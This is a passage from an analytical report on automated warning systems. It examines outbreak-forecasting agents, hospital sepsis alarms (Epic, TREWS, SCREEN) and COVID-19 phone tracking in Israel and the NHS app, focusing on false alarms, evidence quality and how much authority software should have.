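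For rare diseases, the printed rule can rate a week with no cases as Critical. If a state has had no measles in more than 90% of past weeks, the 90th percentile is zero, so a week with no cases reaches the threshold. The working software may treat such diseases separately, but Wei and colleagues do not mention an exception.

In tests, EpiGuard's average forecast errors were 9.68% lower than the next-best system's on five Chinese data series and 14.04% lower on ten American series. In one case study of cyclosporiasis, an intestinal infection, the forecast rose before the official outbreak notice. These tests do not show how often a Critical rating was false or how many outbreaks began while the rating was OK.

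For a new disease with little or no history, a language model sets the risk level from whatever public information it finds. The forecasting tests do not cover this situation, in which an early warning would be most valuable. EpiGuard also saves the procedures from "successful" tasks for reuse. A task counts as successful when the software completes it and the report passes the automatic checks, even if the warning later proves wrong. A bad procedure could therefore become standard if it produces well-formed reports.

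### The case for more autonomy

In *AI Agents and Epidemic Intelligence on Respiratory Infectious Diseases*, a March 2026 viewpoint, Yang, Shan and colleagues argue that agents should do more than display data, because people are slow to combine information from many sources and official verification delays warnings. Agents could work around the clock, assess risk, draft warnings and propose measures while an outbreak is still small.

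In a hypothetical example from Yang and colleagues, an agent finds social media posts about severe coughs and dying poultry in one province, and unidentified viral genetic material in the local wastewater. A second agent estimates that each infected person could soon infect more than 2.5 others. Other agents draft warnings and propose closing live poultry markets, moving antiviral drugs and screening travellers for fever. People verify the warnings and decide on the measures. Yang and colleagues call human oversight a legal and safety requirement before anyone acts on the proposals, although they expect the agents to gain autonomy as confidence in them grows.

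The evidence Yang and colleagues cite supports new detection methods better than it supports autonomous agents. In one study, a language model's analysis of Twitter posts ran about a week ahead of official COVID-19 data. In another, from the Chinese city of Weifang, a machine-learning method had a sensitivity of 100%, compared with 71% for fixed thresholds, and gave warnings about five days earlier. Yang and colleagues do not give the false-alarm rates, and the sensitivity means little without them. Analysts could also use either method without giving the software any further authority.

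The proposal also lets agents make an important decision that the mandatory review does not cover. An agent would check a weak signal against other data and escalate it to experts "only when multiple indicators converge". Until then, the software alone would decide not to alert them. Yang and colleagues argue that this would reduce false alarms while preserving early warning, but the two goals conflict. Suppose three independent indicators each have a 50% chance of showing an outbreak in its first week. Requiring at least two of them to show it, rather than one, would lower the chance of escalation that week from 87.5% to 50%. The first sign of a new disease may be a single article, like those GPHIN's analyst found in December 2019.

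### When several sources repeat one report

Waiting for several indicators makes more sense if they are independent. Suppose the chance of an outbreak in a district is 1 in 100, and a newspaper is ten times as likely to report one if it is real. Each independent report then multiplies the odds of an outbreak by ten:

odds after the reports = odds before × 10 × 10 × …

A report that merely copies an earlier one adds nothing, because it would have appeared whether or not the outbreak was real.

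| Number of reports | Chance of a real outbreak if all are independent | Chance if all copy the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 9% |
| 3 | 91% | 9% |

Software that treated two copies of a report as confirmation would be 91% confident in a rumour when the evidence justified only 9%. In practice, copies may add a little evidence, since a careful editor might phone to check a story before repeating it. Still, several sources that repeat one report should count as roughly one source.

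Independent sources are hard to count because surveillance systems draw on each other. EIOS includes ProMED posts and WHO's outbreak notices, and ARIES searches the same notices. If both systems mention an outbreak, they may be relying on a single document. Yang and colleagues also warn of "circular reporting", in which agents amplify their own signals. For example, an agent's draft could become a published report, a newspaper could quote it, and the agent could then collect the article as new evidence. Yang and colleagues recommend tracking where each claim originated and separating original signals from AI-generated text.

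Rating the quality of sources solves only part of this problem. Syed, Arsevska and colleagues (2025) warn in *Data quality assessment approaches for event-based surveillance systems* that information from multiple news sources can mislead people about health risks, and they propose ways to rate articles and their publishers. But two reputable newspapers that reprint the same agency story would both get good ratings. Removing near-identical texts catches simple reprints but may miss translations and thorough rewrites, which language models have made easy to produce.

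Different types of data can also depend on each other. In another example, Yang and colleagues combine local posts about pneumonia, a rise in coronavirus genetic material in wastewater, and more searches for "fever" and "cough". A frightening news story could produce both the posts and the searches, and might also lead healthy people to visit the pharmacy, but it could not add coronavirus to the wastewater. The wastewater result therefore adds much more to the first report than the searches do, and a call to the district hospital would too.

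Yang and colleagues recommend testing agents in "shadow" mode, in which they run alongside the existing system without sending alerts. This avoids a problem with testing on past outbreaks, whose outcomes may already be in a language model's training data. A shadow test could also measure what the escalation rule misses if the agents record every signal they dismiss and analysts follow up a sample of them.

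## Sepsis alarms in hospitals

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection makes its organs begin to fail. Treatment with fluids and antibiotics soon after onset is associated with fewer deaths (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*). But the early signs, such as a fast pulse and low blood pressure, also occur with bleeding, dehydration and many other conditions. Hospitals therefore use software that searches patients' records for suspicious combinations of signs.

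A nurse can check a sepsis alarm at the bedside within minutes, but each check takes time away from other patients, and treatment prompted by a false alarm can harm the patient.

### From a patient's record to an alarm

Nurses on general wards usually measure vital signs every four to six hours (Shaw, Shaw and Janes, 2026, *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*). Software can recalculate a patient's risk more often, using any data added to the record since the last calculation.

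The Epic Sepsis Model, which comes with the electronic record system that Epic Systems sells to hospitals, estimates a patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. The first version, from 2018, was a logistic regression, which multiplies each fact about the patient by a fixed weight and converts the total into a risk. Its inputs included age, laboratory results and medication. The 2022 version uses gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. It uses 66 features and gives a score from 0 to 100, which ranks patients by risk but isn't a probability. When the score passes a threshold chosen by the hospital, an alarm prompts staff to consider treatment.

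*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) gives Epic's figures for August 2025. The revised model was running in 731 hospitals belonging to 95 organisations, and more than 100 organisations still used the original model.

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, was also trained on past records, but it requires more from the person who receives the alarm. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes a version that sounds an alarm only after a sign of organ dysfunction appears. This shortens the warning time somewhat but presumably prevents many false alarms. A doctor or other senior clinician then records an evaluation confirming or dismissing the suspicion of sepsis. The hospital therefore has a record of what people thought of most alarms, as England's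 syndromic service did.

### The first Epic model at Michigan

Hundreds of hospitals had installed the first Epic model before Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, they report that it missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis, although it raised alarms on 18% of all stays. This works out as a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. For every 1,000 stays, the results were:

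| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alarm | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| All stays | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

Of the 22 patients the model correctly flagged, about 17 had already received timely antibiotics without its help, so an alarm could have helped only the other five. Staff would therefore have had to check about 38 patients to find one whose treatment was late.

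The study also reports an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

Epic had reported much better performance. One of the Michigan researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise. Billing codes show that a patient had sepsis at some point in the stay, but they are a poor guide to when it began, and an alarm's value depends on that timing.

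### When the alarm follows the doctor

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders antibiotics. Once the order is in the record, the software's score rises, and the alarm sounds at 10:15. By 13:00 the patient's organ function has worsened enough to meet the formal definition of sepsis. An evaluator who compares the time of the alarm with the time the definition was met would credit the software with almost three hours' warning, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis when the alarm sounded.

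This could easily happen with the first Epic model because antibiotics were among its inputs. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that the model identified high-risk patients 87% of the time overall, 63% when evaluators used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% when they used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. These figures are probably AUCs, in which case 53% is barely better than chance.

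The commentary concludes that the model had learned clinicians' suspicion instead of physiology. That is a little too strong, since patients may also have fewer abnormal measurements before any doctor suspects sepsis. Still, hospitals buy the software to find patients before doctors do, so the figure for the period before doctors suspect sepsis should matter most to them.

Sepsis-3, the usual definition of sepsis in research, requires organ dysfunction and a suspected infection. Researchers infer the suspicion from orders for a culture and antibiotics, so a patient with sepsis whom nobody treated doesn't count as a case. If a doctor places these orders because of an alarm, they can also help the patient meet the definition, and the alarm is then counted as correct.

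### The revised model in four health systems

The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues covered 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, each of which had adjusted the revised model to its own past data. To compare the systems, the researchers set each one's threshold so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases. The alarm counts in the table were calculated from the reported case rates and predictive values, with each flagged visit counted once.

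| Health system | Threshold score | Alarms that were real | Visits with an alarm, per 1,000 | Median warning before clinicians acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% | about 190 | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% | about 150 | 3.4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 25% | about 85 | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% | about 55 | 3.2 hours |

The revised model is clearly better than the first. On the same patients and at the same sensitivity, 13% to 26% of the revised model's alarms were real, compared with 7% to 14% of the first model's. The revised model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92.

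The thresholds differ so much that one hospital couldn't safely copy another's. At Michigan, an alarm set at 37 would have missed many of the patients caught at 14. The researchers could also set each threshold after seeing the results, but a hospital has to choose one in advance and hope its patients don't change.

Wong and colleagues addressed the timing problem by moving the comparison point back to the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis). The AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is much better evidence than there was for the first model, and it suggests that the new version detects something before clinicians act.

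The warning times in the last column are less impressive than they look. They cover only the patients whom the model caught, and clinicians could see the alarms during the study. If a nurse reads an alarm at noon and a doctor orders a culture at two, the recorded warning time is two hours, even if the doctor would have ordered the culture anyway. The doctor may also have been watching the patient for some time before ordering anything. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that visible alarms may have inflated the accuracy figures, but point out that sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels and that the hospitals had already used alarms from the old model.

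The 60% sensitivity figure also excludes some patients. The developer advises against using scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the study excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis in that hour without one. They made up from 10% of sepsis cases at Emory to 30% at Michigan. If they count as missed, sensitivity falls to about 54% at Emory and 42% at Michigan. An emergency department nurse who is reassured by the absence of an alarm would be relying on the software when it is least dependable.

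### Alarm burden and muting

The software scores each patient repeatedly, so counting each visit once understates the workload. The median patient at Michigan had 93 scores. When Wong and colleagues judged every score separately, they found that staff would have had to evaluate between 21 and 35 high scores to find one followed by sepsis within 12 hours, and between 24 and 69 to find one followed by sepsis within 4 hours.

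Tuttle and colleagues found a similar gap at three hospitals in the Boston area. They tested the revised model, without local adjustment, on 31,951 stays while it ran silently, so the alarms could not affect treatment. The model raised six false alarms for every true one and had an AUC of 0.86 when they counted each patient once, but 24 false alarms for every true one and an AUC of 0.62 when they counted each prediction. Part of the difference arises because, for a patient with sepsis, the per-patient method uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home sooner, which gives them less time to trigger a false alarm.

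The same threshold also gave very different results by age. The model raised a false alarm for about a third of patients over 69 who didn't have sepsis. Among patients under 34, it raised a false alarm for fewer than 1% of those without sepsis, but it caught only 35% of sepsis cases.

A common remedy for too many alarms is to mute them for a while after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend this and found that an eight-hour mute would greatly reduce the number of alarms, though it would not make the remaining ones more accurate. Tuttle and colleagues found that the same mute lowered the AUC from 0.62 to 0.53. Patients who developed sepsis had often triggered a false alarm earlier, and the mute hid the correctly timed alarm that followed.

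The harm from muting repeat alarms depends on what staff do after the first one. A nurse who watches the patient more closely for the rest of the shift may not need a second alarm. But if she dismisses the first, she won't get another about that patient for eight hours, because the software mutes them automatically. Ending the mute early when the score rises sharply would reduce this risk, although neither study tested this.

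Wearable monitors could cause many more alarms. A ward of 30 patients produces 180 sets of readings a day if each patient is measured every four hours, and would produce 43,200 with devices that take readings every minute. If one set in 1,000 triggered a false alarm, the ward would go from about one false alarm every six days to 43 a day. Consecutive readings are similar, so the alarms would come in clusters, but a nurse would still have to silence them.

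Shaw and colleagues reviewed 67 studies and concluded that wearable devices consistently help staff notice deterioration earlier. The effects on length of stay and transfers to intensive care were mixed, and alarm overload was a recurring problem. Sepsis alarms already have this problem. According to the 2026 commentary, staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alarms in 2023.

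### How clinicians used TREWS

Staff responded to TREWS much more often. Over two years at five hospitals, it screened 469,419 visits and raised 31,591 alarms, about 67 per 1,000 visits. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 53% of all alarms within an hour, 73% within three hours and 89% overall. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alarms they evaluated. The system's sensitivity was 82%.

The 38% isn't quite a positive predictive value, because the clinicians had already seen the alarm when they gave their verdicts. A retrospective definition identified sepsis in 2.1% of the visits. The alarm's sensitivity was 82%, so about 8,000 alarms, or 25%, would have been real by that definition, while clinicians confirmed more than 10,000. They may have recognised cases that the definition missed, or the alarm may have influenced some of their verdicts. Both 25% and 38% are good for a sepsis alarm.

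The evidence that TREWS saves lives is weaker. The study that showed lower mortality was a cohort study, as *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* classifies it, not a "prospective multisite trial", as the 2026 commentary calls it. The researchers compared patients whose alarms clinicians confirmed quickly with patients whose alarms went unconfirmed for longer. They did not randomly assign patients to a fast or slow response, so the groups could have differed in other ways.

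An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose the speed of the response has no effect on survival. On quiet shifts, clinicians confirm 80% of alarms quickly and 10% of patients with sepsis die. On busy shifts, they confirm 20% quickly and 20% of patients die, because every part of their care is slower. With 1,000 patients on each kind of shift, the results would be:

| | Quiet shifts | Busy shifts | Deaths |
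|---|---|---|---|
| Fast response | 800 patients, 80 deaths | 200 patients, 40 deaths | 12% |
| Slow response | 200 patients, 20 deaths | 800 patients, 160 deaths | 18% |

Mortality is a third lower among patients whose clinicians responded quickly to the TREWS alarm, although speed made no difference. Researchers can adjust for measured differences such as age and severity of illness, but hospital records may not show how busy a nurse was or how obvious the infection looked. The bias could also make a quick response look less helpful than it is, since clinicians may respond fastest to the sickest patients. Because every patient in both groups had an alarm, the comparison can help show whether a quick response helps, but not what would have happened without TREWS.

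### Effects on deaths

Other observational studies mostly favour sepsis alarms. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alarms. But many hospitals improve their sepsis care in several ways at once, so other changes may explain some of the reduction. *Digital innovation in healthcare* examined the records of 718,000 patients in the English health service and found that the odds of death fell by 5% to 12% after hospital groups introduced screening tools. After adjustment for existing trends, the reduction was significant in only two of three groups.

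The largest randomised test of a hospital sepsis alarm is the SCREEN trial in Saudi Arabia, reported in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024). The alarm used a simple rule instead of machine learning, and sounded when a patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. The trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, required both the bedside nurse and a physician to acknowledge the alarm.

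The trial used a stepped-wedge design. At first, the software ran on all 45 wards with its alarms hidden. Five randomly chosen wards then switched to visible alarms at each step, until all of them had switched. As a result, patients with visible alarms tended to arrive later than those with hidden ones. The trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021, so the later patients arrived during the pandemic. Critical Care Reviews reports that 11.8% of patients in the visible-alarm group had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% in the hidden-alarm group.

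| Outcome | Visible alarms | Hidden alarms | Adjusted effect of visible alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | Risk 15% lower |
| Cardiac arrest or similar emergency call | 1.0% | 0.6% | Odds 24% higher |
| New dialysis or similar kidney treatment | 4.5% | 3.6% | Odds 20% higher |
| New *Clostridioides difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | Odds 30% higher |

The raw death rates were almost the same with and without the alarms. The 15% reduction (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%) appears only after adjustment for the period and the ward. Some adjustment is necessary, because an unadjusted comparison would attribute the pandemic's effect on deaths to the alarms. But the result then depends on whether the statistical model correctly accounted for how the pandemic changed from month to month. The trial is the best available evidence that a sepsis alarm can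 save lives, but that evidence is only moderately strong.

The estimates of harm come from similar models, so the same caution applies. Patients who triggered a visible alarm were more likely to start new antibiotics than those who triggered a hidden one (81% compared with 72%), and *C. difficile*, a bowel infection, often follows antibiotic use. However, infections with new drug-resistant bacteria were less common with visible alarms, which overtreatment alone doesn't explain.

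SCREEN's result doesn't necessarily apply to the Epic model or TREWS, because the trial tested an alarm together with a response procedure. Nearly three-quarters of nurses and physicians acknowledged the alarms. A more accurate score that staff ignore could easily do less good than the trial's crude rule did.

### What sepsis software could do without a clinician

In all of these studies, clinicians decided on tests and treatment. The software flagged patients, and in SCREEN it also recommended steps such as a lactate test. A hospital could give the software more authority in stages, but the consequences of a false alarm would be more serious at each stage.

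Sepsis software already interrupts staff without a person approving each alarm. At Michigan, the revised model would raise about 165 false alarms and 25 true ones per 1,000 visits. If each check took ten minutes, nurses would spend a little over an hour on false alarms for every patient with sepsis the model caught. That burden seems reasonable if the patient gets treatment sooner, but repeat alarms and the fatigue they cause would add to it.

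The next step is to open an order set, a prepared list of tests and drugs that a doctor can approve with a few clicks. This is still formally a recommendation, but it makes agreeing with the software quicker than disagreeing, which invites automation bias. Even SCREEN's prompts seem to have changed treatment considerably: 14.4% of patients with visible alarms received intravenous fluids within 12 hours, compared with 6.8% of those with hidden ones. Extra fluid can be dangerous for someone with heart failure.

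Software that ordered blood tests itself could save time, since clinicians did not evaluate almost half of the TREWS alarms within an hour. A lactate result might be ready when the doctor arrived. A false alarm would mean an unnecessary blood draw for the patient and extra work for the laboratory, but a nurse who had to draw the blood could still question the order. Authority to order blood tests is probably the easiest extension to defend, provided the hospital limits how often the software may order them for one patient.

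Automatic orders for blood cultures need more care because skin bacteria can contaminate a sample and lead to antibiotics that the patient doesn't need. If the sepsis score treats a culture order as a sign that a doctor suspects infection, an automatic order would also raise the score without any new evidence of infection. An outbreak agent could make a similar error by counting its own published report as new evidence. Evaluators who use Sepsis-3 would also have to separate the software's orders from the doctors', or they would count automatic orders as signs that a clinician suspected infection.

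Starting antibiotics automatically would save the most time for patients with sepsis but do the most harm to patients without it. At the positive predictive values in the four-system study, the software would treat between three and seven patients without sepsis for each one with it. Some of them would need antibiotics for another infection, but others would risk an allergic reaction or *C. difficile* without any benefit. If a doctor disagreed an hour later and cancelled the treatment, the patient would already have received the first dose.

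Hospitals could remove much of the delay in treating sepsis without letting the software start treatment on its own. An alarm could signal the pharmacy to prepare the antibiotic while a doctor examines the patient, so a false alarm would waste a dose rather than result in unnecessary treatment.

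## Quarantine orders and advice issued by phone tracking

During the COVID-19 pandemic, some governments used software that sent its output straight to the person concerned, whereas a sepsis alarm goes to a nurse or doctor, who decides what happens to the patient. In Israel, people received text messages, based on phone records, ordering them to isolate at home for up to 14 days. In England and Wales, the NHS COVID-19 app told users that they had been near an infected person and advised them to isolate, but they could ignore the advice. In China, a coloured code on a person's phone determined whether they could enter a building or board a train.

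The Israeli and British systems automated contact tracing, the search for people a patient may have infected. Traditionally, a tracer asks the patient who they have met, then phones those people one by one.

### From a positive test to an isolation order in Israel

Israel's domestic security service, the Shin Bet, joined the tracing effort in March 2020 with a tool built for counter-terrorism. Israel Hayom's *Israel's virus surveillance tool tests its democratic norms* (2021) cites Israeli media reports that the service had used the tool for two decades. The tool reportedly collects data on everyone who uses telephone services in the country, including each phone's location, web browsing history, and incoming and outgoing calls and texts, but not the content of those calls and texts.

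The Israeli Supreme Court's *Ben Meir v. Prime Minister* (2020) describes the procedure. After a positive test, the health ministry sent the Shin Bet the patient's name, identity number, phone number and date of diagnosis. The Shin Bet reconstructed the patient's movements over the previous 14 days and looked for people who had been near the patient for more than 15 minutes. It gave the ministry their names, identity numbers, phone numbers and dates of birth, with the date and place of each exposure. The ministry then texted these people to isolate for 14 days and to report on its website that they were doing so.

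The government told the court that the matching was largely automatic. The Shin Bet made random quality checks, and recipients could object after receiving the message. This puts the system close to acting alone on the five-level scale, because the order took effect before anyone asked recipients where they had been.

### Why the tool flagged the wrong people

A contact was someone who had spent at least 15 minutes within two metres of a patient, according to the State Comptroller of Israel's 2020 interim audit, *Use of Security Service's Tech Capability to Assist with Epidemiological Studies*. That distance is hard to measure with a tool made to track suspects around a country. *Tracking Citizens* (Verfassungsblog, 2021) reports that the tool flagged people on different floors of a building, or in different flats, as close contacts.

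The Shin Bet keeps its methods secret, but simple geometry shows why it is difficult to identify contacts from phone locations. Suppose a system can place a phone only to within 20 metres. A circle with a radius of 20 metres covers 100 times the area of one with a radius of two metres. If people were spread evenly, only about one in 100 of those inside the larger circle would be close enough to the patient to count as a contact. The 15-minute rule excludes people who walk past, but not an upstairs neighbour or someone on the other side of an office wall, who may stay in the same place for hours.

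The tool also missed people. By 3 August 2020 the ministry had sent the Shin Bet the details of 62,219 patients, but the service had examined the contacts of only 43,250. The State Comptroller of Israel proposed, as one remedy, that testing staff record the phone number each person had actually used in the previous 14 days.

### How many contacts were infected

By that date the Shin Bet had located 499,577 contacts, of whom 17,719 later tested positive. Interviewers found far fewer contacts, but a much larger share of them were infected.

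| | Phone tracking | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts found per patient, on average | 11.6 | 3.4 to 4.9 |
| Share of contacts who later tested positive | 3.5% | About 24% |
| People isolated for each infected contact | 28 | 4 |

The averages for interviews come from a companion audit, the State Comptroller of Israel's *Epidemiological Studies to Break the Chain of Transmossion*. If everyone served the full 14 days, phone tracking led to nearly 400 days of isolation for each infected contact, compared with fewer than 60 for interviews.

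The Shin Bet said in September that its share had risen to 4.6%. The health ministry adjusted for family members and duplicate contacts and put it at 7.3% for the second period of tracking, which began in July. The higher figure is still less than a third of the interviewers' share.

Location error explains only part of the gap. Patients remember the people they live with and talk to, who are more likely to catch the virus than a stranger who sat behind them on a bus. A lower share of the contacts identified by phone tracking would therefore have been infected even if the locations had been perfect. An order to a person who was exposed is correct under the rules whether or not that person falls ill, so the 3.5% figure does not mean that the other 96.5% of orders were mistakes.

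Objections are better evidence of outright mistakes. Between 1 July and 26 August 2020, the ministry's call centres accepted about 62% of objections to isolation and rejected about 13%, according to an audit by the State Comptroller of Israel. They closed the rest for other reasons, so they accepted about five in six of the objections they decided. The Comptroller doesn't say that all of these objections concerned phone tracking. But *Phone tracing of corona patients more effective that traditional contact tracing* (Shoval and Yasur Beit-Or, 2020) presents the 62% as evidence of the Shin Bet's false positives.

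The Israeli Supreme Court's *בג"ץ 6732/20* (2021) cites figures given to a parliamentary committee in February 2021, which show that more than half of the people who received a message objected and that the ministry upheld about two-thirds of the objections. People who object are more likely than others to have received a wrong order, so their success rate can't be applied to everyone. But so many people objected that the ministry cancelled at least a third of all orders, and this doesn't count any wrong orders that went unchallenged. Verfassungsblog puts the share of unjustified messages at about 40%. Some of the cancelled orders may have been correct, since officials could not easily disprove a claim to have been alone at home. Still, an error rate near a third is very high for an order that confines someone for two weeks.

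Recipients had to isolate until the ministry decided on their objection, and the ministry had to issue any rejection, with reasons, within 24 hours. Anyone wrongly ordered to isolate therefore had to notice the mistake, contest it and stay in isolation for at least some hours while waiting. Someone who did not know they could object, or could not remember where they had been on the day in question, might have to isolate for the full 14 days.

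### The case for automatic notice

The main arguments for phone tracking were speed and scale, and both were strong in the summer of 2020. Contact tracing works best if contacts isolate within 24 to 48 hours of the patient's test result. Auditors examined 76 interview files from Jerusalem for June and July and found that about 64% of the interviews had begun four or more days after the result. In 22 of the files, the interviewer had recorded only family members or no contacts.

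Phone records don't depend on a patient's memory or willingness to talk, and they can identify a stranger whom the patient could not have named. Shoval and Yasur Beit-Or report that phone tracking found 394,701 people and interviews found 132,762. (They call these people "patients", but the figures match the audit's comparison of contacts for July and August.) The two groups apparently overlapped by only about 7%, so tracking found many people the interviews missed.

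Interviewers nevertheless probably found at least as many infected people as phone tracking did. If the shares that tested positive stayed the same throughout those two months, interviewers found about 32,000 infected contacts and phone tracking found 14,000 to 29,000, depending on which of the three percentages is right. Phone tracking also required three times as many people to isolate.

Estimates of how much phone tracking contributed depend on how cases are counted. Kabir (2020), in *Spy Agency's Phone Surveillance Detected a Third of Israel's Covid-19 Cases*, reports that a health ministry document credited the Shin Bet with detecting 4,089 cases by 10 May, about a third of all known cases. The State Comptroller of Israel gives a similar figure of almost 30% for the period to August. But some of these people would have been identified without the tracking. By December, surveillance alone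 accounted for 7% of case detection, according to a wire report in the Lincoln Daily News (2021). The figure for surveillance alone is the relevant one for deciding whether to continue the tracking, because it estimates what would be lost by stopping. The chair of the parliamentary committee that oversaw the programme asked for the data in this form after the ministry had switched between absolute numbers and percentages in different documents.

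Meanwhile the alternative, investigation by interviewers, had improved. Israel had about 1,000 interviewers in the summer and about 3,000 by November. The State Comptroller of Israel's *Epidemiological Investigations to Break the Covid-19 Infection Chains* (2021) found that they completed at least 95% of their investigations when there were no more than 3,000 new cases a day, and 89% at the peak in January 2021. Investigations began, on average, 5 to 12 hours after the test result, which was longer than the two-hour target but shorter than the earlier delay of four days.

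The government argued that tracking was still faster, because an interview could take 4 to 12 hours. That is a good reason to send a message at once, but a weaker one for making it binding before anyone has checked it. The ministry could have immediately advised people to stay at home, then had a tracer phone within a day to confirm the exposure and issue the order. Most people would probably have stayed at home in the meantime, and tracers would have caught many of the cases in which the supposed contact merely lived two floors above the patient. There were almost 400,000 contacts in two months, far more than the interviewers available in July could have called, but calling some of them might have been possible later.

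### What the Supreme Court allowed

The Israeli Supreme Court ruled twice on phone tracking by the Shin Bet security service. The government had first relied on emergency regulations, then on a clause in the law governing the Shin Bet that lets the government give the service other tasks vital to national security. In April 2020 the court accepted the clause as a temporary basis for the tracking because the epidemic posed a severe and imminent danger, but held that tracking could continue beyond the end of the month only if parliament passed a temporary law. The judges considered the invasion of privacy especially serious because a security service was carrying it out, and because the method was compulsory and partly secret.

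The court made an exception for journalists, whose sources might fear being identified. The Shin Bet could track an infected journalist only with consent. Officials would instead interview a journalist who refused, and ask them to warn any sources they had met. Justice Noam Sohlberg dissented on this point, arguing that people exposed to a sick journalist had a right to a prompt warning. His objection is reasonable, but the exception applied to only about 5,000 people, and interviewers could still trace their contacts.

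Parliament passed a law in July 2020 with several safeguards:

- The government could authorise tracking for up to 21 days at a time, and only if it was convinced that no suitable alternative existed.
- The ministry could request help only when there had been more than 200 new patients that day or the day before.
- A parliamentary committee could cancel or shorten an authorisation, and had to approve every second one.
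- The law would expire after six months.

In practice these safeguards limited the tracking very little. The government renewed its authorisation twelve times, so the tracking never stopped. Then parliament dissolved, which automatically extended the law until July 2021. From October 2020 the government's Privacy Protection Authority recommended an end to blanket tracking. The Shin Bet also wanted a smaller role. In December its deputy head proposed that once full use had ended, the service should normally track only patients who refused to talk or named an implausible number of contacts. If there were 3,000 new cases a day, it would also track patients whom interviewers had not reached within a day. It would return to tracking everyone only above 4,000 new cases a day.

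The Shin Bet proposed tying the system's authority to how many cases the interviewers could handle, and anyone could have checked whether that threshold had been crossed. The government adopted no such rule. The Israeli Supreme Court found that the government had never set measurable criteria for its decisions, and that the scope of the tracking had not changed while the number of interviewers tripled and millions of people were vaccinated.

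*The legality of using surveillance technology*, by Israel's Mission in Geneva, reports that six of the seven judges ruled against unlimited tracking on 1 March 2021. The judges left the law in force but restricted its use. From 14 March, the government could track only patients who did not cooperate with an interview or reported no contacts, and it had to publish criteria for using tracking.

The ruling limited whose contacts the Shin Bet could trace, which would greatly reduce the number of wrong orders but not make the remaining orders more accurate. Chief Justice Esther Hayut treated privacy as the main right at stake, because the duty to isolate came from other legislation that the petitioners had not challenged. She cited the high rate of successful objections only as a sign that the tool was of limited use. Her deputy, Hanan Melcer, gave the errors more weight and wrote that they had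 sent tens of thousands of people into needless isolation.

Ynet reports that, about a year after his audit, the State Comptroller criticised a government plan to resume tracking patients' phones and repeated that only about 3.5% of the contacts had turned out to be infected.

### Advice from the NHS app

Israel also had a voluntary app. *Fear of panoptic surveillance* describes how the health ministry launched HaMagen ("the protector") six days after the Shin Bet began its work. The app logged its user's location, compared it with the movements of known patients and advised the user to isolate after a possible exposure. It never became popular. In one week of the summer of 2020, 71,600 people downloaded it and 74,000 removed it. The ministry had aimed for 1.68 million installations and got about a million.

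The NHS app in England and Wales was voluntary too, but it did not record where its users went. Phones with the app exchanged random codes by Bluetooth, a short-range radio signal, whenever they came near each other. A user who tested positive could agree to release the codes that their phone had sent out. Every other phone then checked whether it had received any of them and calculated a risk score, in outline:

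risk score = time near the infected user × weight for closeness × weight for infectiousness

The app estimated distance from signal strength, and infectiousness from how close in time the meeting was to the start of the other user's illness. If the score passed a threshold that roughly matched Israel's definition of a contact, the phone displayed a notice.

Suppose closeness counts as 1 at two metres and a quarter at four metres, and the threshold is 15. Fifteen minutes at two metres from someone at their most infectious would score 15 and trigger a notice. Forty minutes at four metres would score only 10, but 70 minutes at that distance would score 17.5. If the other person were past their peak and half as infectious, the same 70 minutes would score 8.75.

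Signal strength is a rough guide to distance. A phone in a back pocket can seem farther away than it is because the body absorbs part of the signal. But walls and floors weaken the signal too, so an upstairs neighbour would tend to get a lower score than someone in the same room. The Israeli tool apparently did not distinguish between the two.

A Bluetooth app can only detect a meeting if both people have it. If users were spread evenly, the app would cover a quarter of all meetings if half the population used it, and 4% if a fifth did. The Shin Bet's tracking avoided this problem because it did not require anyone's consent.

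The app's notice had no legal force. A person contacted by a human tracer had a legal duty to isolate, but the law exempted people who had heard only from the app. The exemption suited the app's design, because the matching took place on the user's phone and the health service did not know who had received a notice. It could not have enforced an order by sending the police to the address or fining someone who went to work. An order would also have been unfair, because the health service could not phone to ask whether the user had been behind a protective screen or in the next flat, and a user who doubted the notice had little information to judge it by.

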